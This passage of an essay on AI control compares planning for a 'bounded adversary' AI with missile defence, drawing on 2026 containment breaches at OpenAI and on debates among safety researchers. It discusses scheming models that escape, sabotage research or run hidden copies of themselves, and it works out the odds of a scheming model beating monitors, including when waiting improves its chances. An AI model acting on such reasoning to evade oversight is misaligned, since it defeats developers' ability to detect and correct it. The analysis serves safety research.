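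OpenAI is less confident about cybersecurity in the wider world. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. OpenAI has advantages over a typical defender because it controls the attacker's surroundings and the computing power the attacker runs on. Those advantages could keep d close to g for longer inside the company than outside it, but OpenAI has not published evidence that its safeguards are improving as fast as its models.

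### A split among staff

People inside Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether safeguards can catch up. Mills reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

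The article cites anonymous sources and does not give the number of employees who hold each view, so it is better evidence that a serious dispute exists than of which side is larger. It is consistent with OpenAI's public statements about its pauses and its need for stronger safeguards.

Staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. This would protect against misuse by outsiders, but OpenAI's July incident happened during an internal test. A company would also have strong reasons to keep using such a model heavily. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. And outsiders would lose the evidence from public use, which METR relied on when it judged Opus 4.6.

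OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow time to strengthen security.

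## Whether planning for a bounded adversary is sound

Since even supporters of control don't expect a bound to last forever, the case for planning around one depends on what developers achieve in the meantime. It has four premises:

1. The first models that could do great harm by scheming will still be limited in ability.
2. Safeguards can hold against models of that ability.
3. The work those models do, or the time the safeguards gain, will help people make stronger models safe.
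4. Developers will stop once their models pass the bound.

All four premises are empirical, but people can check some much sooner than others. Developers can already test their models' abilities and their own safeguards, though imperfectly. They can't fully judge whether today's models helped make later ones safe until those models exist. The premise about stopping is a forecast of how companies will behave under pressure. The premises about ability and safeguards are enough to show that control makes early models less dangerous, but a developer needs all four to treat control as part of a route to safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

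### Early danger and later danger

Wentworth (2025) objects in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that control addresses only a small part of the problem. He considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible estimate of the chance that an early model schemes successfully. But he thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence, and that early models matter mainly because developers will rely on them to work out how to align superintelligence.

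To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose early models have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if they don't, later models have a 50 percent chance. The table compares this baseline with three cases in which control eliminates the early risk.

| Case | Early risk | Later risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| Control, with no effect on later models | 0% | 50% | 50% |
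| Control, and early models' safety work helps | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Control, and early models' safety work misleads | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Even perfect control of early models lowers the overall risk by only five points if nothing else changes. It could easily raise or lower the later risk by more than that.

Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described the limits of control reasonably well but had not shown that control deserves less than about 20 percent of safety research. He considers it "robustly good" to stop early models from escaping or sabotaging research, and expects control techniques to reduce the risk even from moderately superintelligent models. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither had really argued the point they disagree on, which is whether scheming in early models is likely and hard to fix compared with other problems. The incidents of 2026 give each of them some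 support. OpenAI and Anthropic found no hidden goals behind the incidents, but the incidents also showed that a developer needs strong safeguards even against models that aren't scheming.

### Safety research done by models

Wentworth expects the typical failure to involve no scheming. A developer asks an early model how to align a superintelligence, and the model produces an answer that looks right. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so the developer acts on it untested. Asking the model to criticize its own proposal may not help, because an argument that satisfies a particular team of researchers is easier to find than a real solution.

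Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute share this concern. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that training on human approval leaves a model with the kinds of mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Most sciences recover from errors because later experiments expose them, but an error in alignment research might not be exposed until a dangerous model is released.

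Bowkis and colleagues also warn about ten papers that each support a model's safety but share an unnoticed assumption. In the example at the start, passing ten independent tests lowered the estimated chance of scheming from 5 percent to about one in 20,000. If all ten tests share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and detect nothing when it is wrong, the estimate falls only to about one in 190.

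Some researchers are more hopeful. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, thinks developers can aim for a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also sees a real chance of success, along with many ways to fail. But the researchers Transformer asked knew of no public test for whether a model is trustworthy enough for this work, and control can't replace such a test, because a model that is unable to escape can still be wrong.

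The premise is easier to defend if early models are meant to gain time rather than deliver a finished solution. People can check a mathematical proof or attack security software to see if it breaks. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a rough strategy draft for AI developers, suggests using AI to develop technology for verifying international AI agreements, and notes that people could check or red-team much of this work. A developer could benefit from such work without trusting the model's judgment about its successors.

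### Risks that a shield invites

Safeguards might also make people less careful. Kulveit (2025) argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that if a fairly weak model escaped and did moderate damage, governments might take the danger seriously. Control would prevent that warning, so the first visible failure might come from a much stronger model. He expects companies to describe the attempts they stop in vague, reassuring terms. In the discussion of his essay, he compared control to a dam that holds back a ten-year flood but not a fifty-year one. People feel safe and build closer to the river, so the larger flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

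One commenter replied that the attempts most worth stopping would rarely serve as public warnings. A model that sabotaged research or secretly ran an unmonitored copy of itself would do so inside the company, and perhaps nobody would find out without monitoring. Another commenter argued that the mistakes people might make later don't justify leaving them unprotected now.

The record of 2026 is mixed on this point. OpenAI's July breach, which reached another company, led to a pause and much publicity, as Kulveit would expect. But OpenAI also paused and informed the public after the September breach, which its monitors flagged within minutes. So companies don't always play down incidents they catch, although outsiders can't know how many go undisclosed.

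Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a more general form of the dam argument. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would only make the fall worse. By the same reasoning, AI safeguards do harm if a failure is certain, failures of more powerful systems are worse, and safeguards delay the first failure until the system is more powerful.

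Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards could improve as fast as the models do, because safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last. Even if safeguards and models were evenly matched on average, the balance would fluctuate, and the safeguards could fail in a single bad period. The point about fluctuation is a fair criticism of the earlier formula for how long a bound lasts, which treats both rates of improvement as steady.

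A developer that sets a threat bound is in effect promising to stop and pull back if its AI exceeds that bound, so planning for a bounded adversary is only as sound as the promise. The ai2040 roadmap predicts that companies will go past the relevant thresholds. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* raises the related concern that Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which both plan to use early AI to align later AI, may not devote the necessary resources to it when the time comes. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will stop for about two weeks, but no company has yet stopped for long enough to lose its place to a rival.

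### The same dispute over missile shields

Supporters of a limited missile shield often present it as insurance. In *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002), Dean Wilkening of Stanford University argued that a shield could protect the United States if diplomacy and deterrence both failed. His example of adequate performance was an 80 percent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of fewer than ten. He recommended only about 20 interceptors, to avoid threatening China, which then had about 20 ICBMs.

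Costlow (2022), in *Vulnerability Is No Virtue and Defense Is No Vice*, argues for a larger shield that could also defeat limited strikes by Russia or China. Either country might hope to frighten the United States out of a regional war by firing a few missiles. Costlow argues that a shield would raise the "entry price" of such an attack by forcing the attacker to fire many more, and that the threat of retaliation is more likely to deter a large attack than a small one. Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, adds that a shield doesn't need to cover the whole country to make an adversary less confident that it could coerce the United States this way.

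Both supporters and critics expect a shield to make American leaders bolder. Costlow sees this as a benefit because leaders could accept risks in defending allies that they would otherwise refuse. Wilkening likewise thought the main benefit was letting the United States intervene more safely against a small nuclear-armed state. Critics fear that leaders would take such risks behind a shield that doesn't work. Costlow considers it very unlikely that a shield would make leaders careless about striking first, because they would still worry about failed weapons, surviving enemy missiles and opposition at home. But greater boldness in defending allies is justified only if the shield is as good as leaders believe. An AI developer takes the same kind of risk when it gives a model wider access because the safeguards did well in a test.

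Confidence in a defense against a bounded threat can persist after the threat exceeds those bounds. In *Planning a Ballistic Missile Defense System of Systems*, Gompert and Isaacson (1999) called the 20-interceptor system then under development a "point solution to a point problem". If each warhead took four interceptors, the system could stop no more than five warheads. They feared that exaggerated confidence and vested interests would keep it funded as the threat outgrew it. They did not reject a first system against North Korea, but they wanted planners to develop defenses against larger and more varied threats alongside it.

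The two sides disagree more sharply about how adversaries respond. Costlow points out that the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles faster after the United States gave up its only homeland defense in the mid-1970s. Ellis argues that China's recent buildup is far out of proportion to the modest American system. On the other side, Lamb and Grego note that in 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced new Russian weapons as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Brookings' *Defending America* gives less weight to an arms race than to the risk that Russia or China would give decoys to a country such as North Korea. Such help could almost immediately make a weak attacker more capable than the defense was designed to handle.

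Neither side's evidence gives a defender much reason to rely on a bound, because arsenals grew and changed whether or not missile defense was the cause. At least in China's case, American restraint could not have kept the threat within its old limits.

*For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome* (Panda, 2026) proposes a compromise between the two positions. Panda would defend selected sites, such as early-warning radars, command centers and submarine ports, instead of the whole country. This would take fewer interceptors and do less to threaten Russia's and China's ability to retaliate. He acknowledges that such defenses would struggle against ICBM warheads, which arrive at more than 22 times the speed of sound, though they would do better against cruise missiles. An AI developer could similarly put its strongest safeguards around the systems where a single successful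 attack would be hardest to reverse, such as those it uses to train the next model.

### Where the comparison breaks

An AI developer knows its potential adversary far better than a missile defender does, because it built the model and can run it thousands of times and examine its internal activity. The developer can also expect, at least for a while, to be the last to adapt. Wilkening warned missile planners not to assume this, because an attacker can often study a defense for years before designing a way around it. That is harder for small countries, which can't easily see how their decoys look to infrared sensors in space. American observers may also learn more from these countries' flight tests than the countries' own engineers do. A finished AI model is at an even greater disadvantage, because it stays the same while engineers improve the safeguards around it. The developer keeps this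 advantage until the next model, which may have learned about the safeguards from its training data.

A developer that catches a model scheming once can also withdraw every copy of it, whereas intercepting one missile does nothing to the missiles still in their silos. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of detection, and otherwise fails unnoticed, a model that keeps trying has about a 5 percent chance (1 in 21) of succeeding before the developer first catches it. If the developer dismissed nine detections as malfunctions and acted only on the tenth, the chance would be about 39 percent. A scheming model that understood these odds might wait until they improved before trying anything.

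AI control has nothing like nuclear retaliation to deter attackers above the bound, but an AI developer can partly make up for this by declining to use a model.

In other ways the developer is worse off than a missile defender. A missile comes from outside, but an AI model may work on the company's own code, including the code for its safeguards. It already has access that an outside attacker would have to steal. The threat also grows faster, over months instead of years.

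Unlike missiles, AI models also help to build their successors. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation would supply much of the evidence that the next is safe. If every assessment had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations would be 40 percent. The true figure could be higher, because a scheming model that passed by mistake would help to assess the next one.

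Competition gives an AI developer a reason to deploy a potentially adversarial AI sooner and with fewer restrictions, whereas a rival country's arsenal gives a government a reason to strengthen its missile defense. Transformer describes the leading developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none seems willing to slow down unless the others do. A developer's greatest advantage over a missile defender is that it can stop using the adversary, but competition discourages it from doing so.

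### Nitze's cost test for AI safeguards

Nitze wanted a missile defense that was effective, could survive an attack on itself, and cost less to expand than to overcome. The evidence that AI safeguards are effective covers only some models and some kinds of attack. OpenAI's rule is that its most advanced research models stop if the central control system goes down. This is a good design for surviving an attack, but it would not help if a model corrupted the system while leaving it running.

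The cost condition needs some adjustment because the developer pays for both the scheming model's abilities and the safeguards against it. The developer pays for greater abilities to get more useful work, so it should compare the cost of additional safeguards with the value of the additional work. The ai2040 roadmap includes this comparison in its definition of "Max-C", the most capable AI that a developer can keep under control. A model is beyond Max-C if the safeguards can't reliably contain it or cost too much relative to the work it does.

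OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as its models do, which seems manageable. But suppose a new model did 30 percent more useful work with the same computing power and needed monitoring that used 60 percent as much computing power as the model. Out of 100 units of computing power, the old model would have about 83 for its work. The new one would have 62.5, enough to do what the old model does with about 81. The developer would gain nothing by switching, even if the new safeguards worked perfectly. Human review might impose a limit sooner, since, according to the roadmap, people would eventually need to hold stronger models back until they understood the research.

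Costlow rejects Nitze's cost test for missile defense, arguing that almost any weapon would fail it and that a shield's value depends on what it protects. By that standard, AI developers could justify spending far more on safeguards than they do. The marginal cost is still worth tracking, because if each new model needs disproportionately more monitoring than the last, the developer has a warning that it is getting close to the bound.

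### A model just above the bound

Suppose a developer's safeguards hold against models up to 100 points on some scale of ability. Its tests put a new model at 95, but the true figure is 102. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* notes that Google's safety plan relies on someone knowing which level of ability is dangerous and on tests that can reveal when a model has reached it. In this example the developer knows the dangerous level, but its tests fail to show that the model has passed it.

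If the safeguards weaken gradually, a scheming model might have a 3 percent chance of success per attempt instead of 1 percent. It might not know that its odds had improved, and it could decide to wait. Meanwhile, the developer would keep trusting the model's work, including its research on the safety of the next model. A mistake of seven points could therefore cause most of its harm one model generation later, when the developer relies on that research to judge a stronger system.

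The developer can't react if it doesn't know that its models have crossed the bound, so it has to leave a margin in advance. If the errors in its tests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, it must stop at a measured score of about 92 to be 95 percent sure that the true score is below the bound of 100. Those eight points are about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, or three and a half months at twice that pace, and a delay that long could use up a company's entire lead. But a developer that uses its models right up to a measured score of 100 has about an even chance of being over the bound.

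The developer can also reduce the harm from an unnoticed crossing. It can have people, or tests that don't depend on the model, check any result it will use to judge the model's successor. It can prefer safeguards that fail gradually, and it can follow Gompert and Isaacson's advice to start on the next defense while the present one still works.

### A model known to be above the bound

Suppose the developer knows its model is above the bound, and a rival is six months behind. Control no longer gives the developer a reason to call the model safe. It might still trust the model's alignment, but if that trust is misplaced, it can't count on its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. Its main argument for going ahead is likely to be that the rival would be less careful.

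That argument is sometimes correct. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if the developer goes ahead, 40 percent if it stops and the rival takes the lead, and 10 percent if its decision persuades the rival or governments to stop as well. Stopping is safer if it has more than a one in three chance of persuading them. These figures are invented. A real developer would also have to guess at them, and it would have a commercial interest in thinking badly of its rival. If two companies each go ahead because they believe the other is more reckless, at least one is mistaken.

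The ai2040 roadmap considers a responsible developer with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, it recommends pausing once models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. The developer would spend most of its lead making those models trustworthy and save some for the work they do afterward. The roadmap would accept some risk of losing control earlier to have more time at that stage. It calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan.

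The roadmap also presents stopping and being overtaken as a serious option for the developer, which could then put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever was ahead. Stopping would also be a credible signal of alarm because the developer would be giving up so much. Competitors might not use the research successfully, but the roadmap warns that this concern could be a self-serving excuse for staying in the race. It describes the option as politically unlikely because chief executives will want to stay ahead.

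A developer has options between using a new model fully and not using it at all. It could return most work to an older model that is still below the bound and give the new one only isolated tasks whose results people can check. It would lose some of its lead but could keep earning money and doing research while it repaired its safeguards. This is safer than carrying on as before, though isolation has failed twice at OpenAI.

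The time available for safety work depends heavily on who else acts. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. Strong action by the US government could provide one to three years, and close international cooperation about ten. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

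The ABM Treaty is a precedent for such an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a nationwide missile shield on condition that the other did the same, and both could check compliance by using satellites to look for large radars and launch sites. Governments have no equally good way to see what AI systems a rival is training, so a developer facing this choice today can't count on a treaty within its six months.
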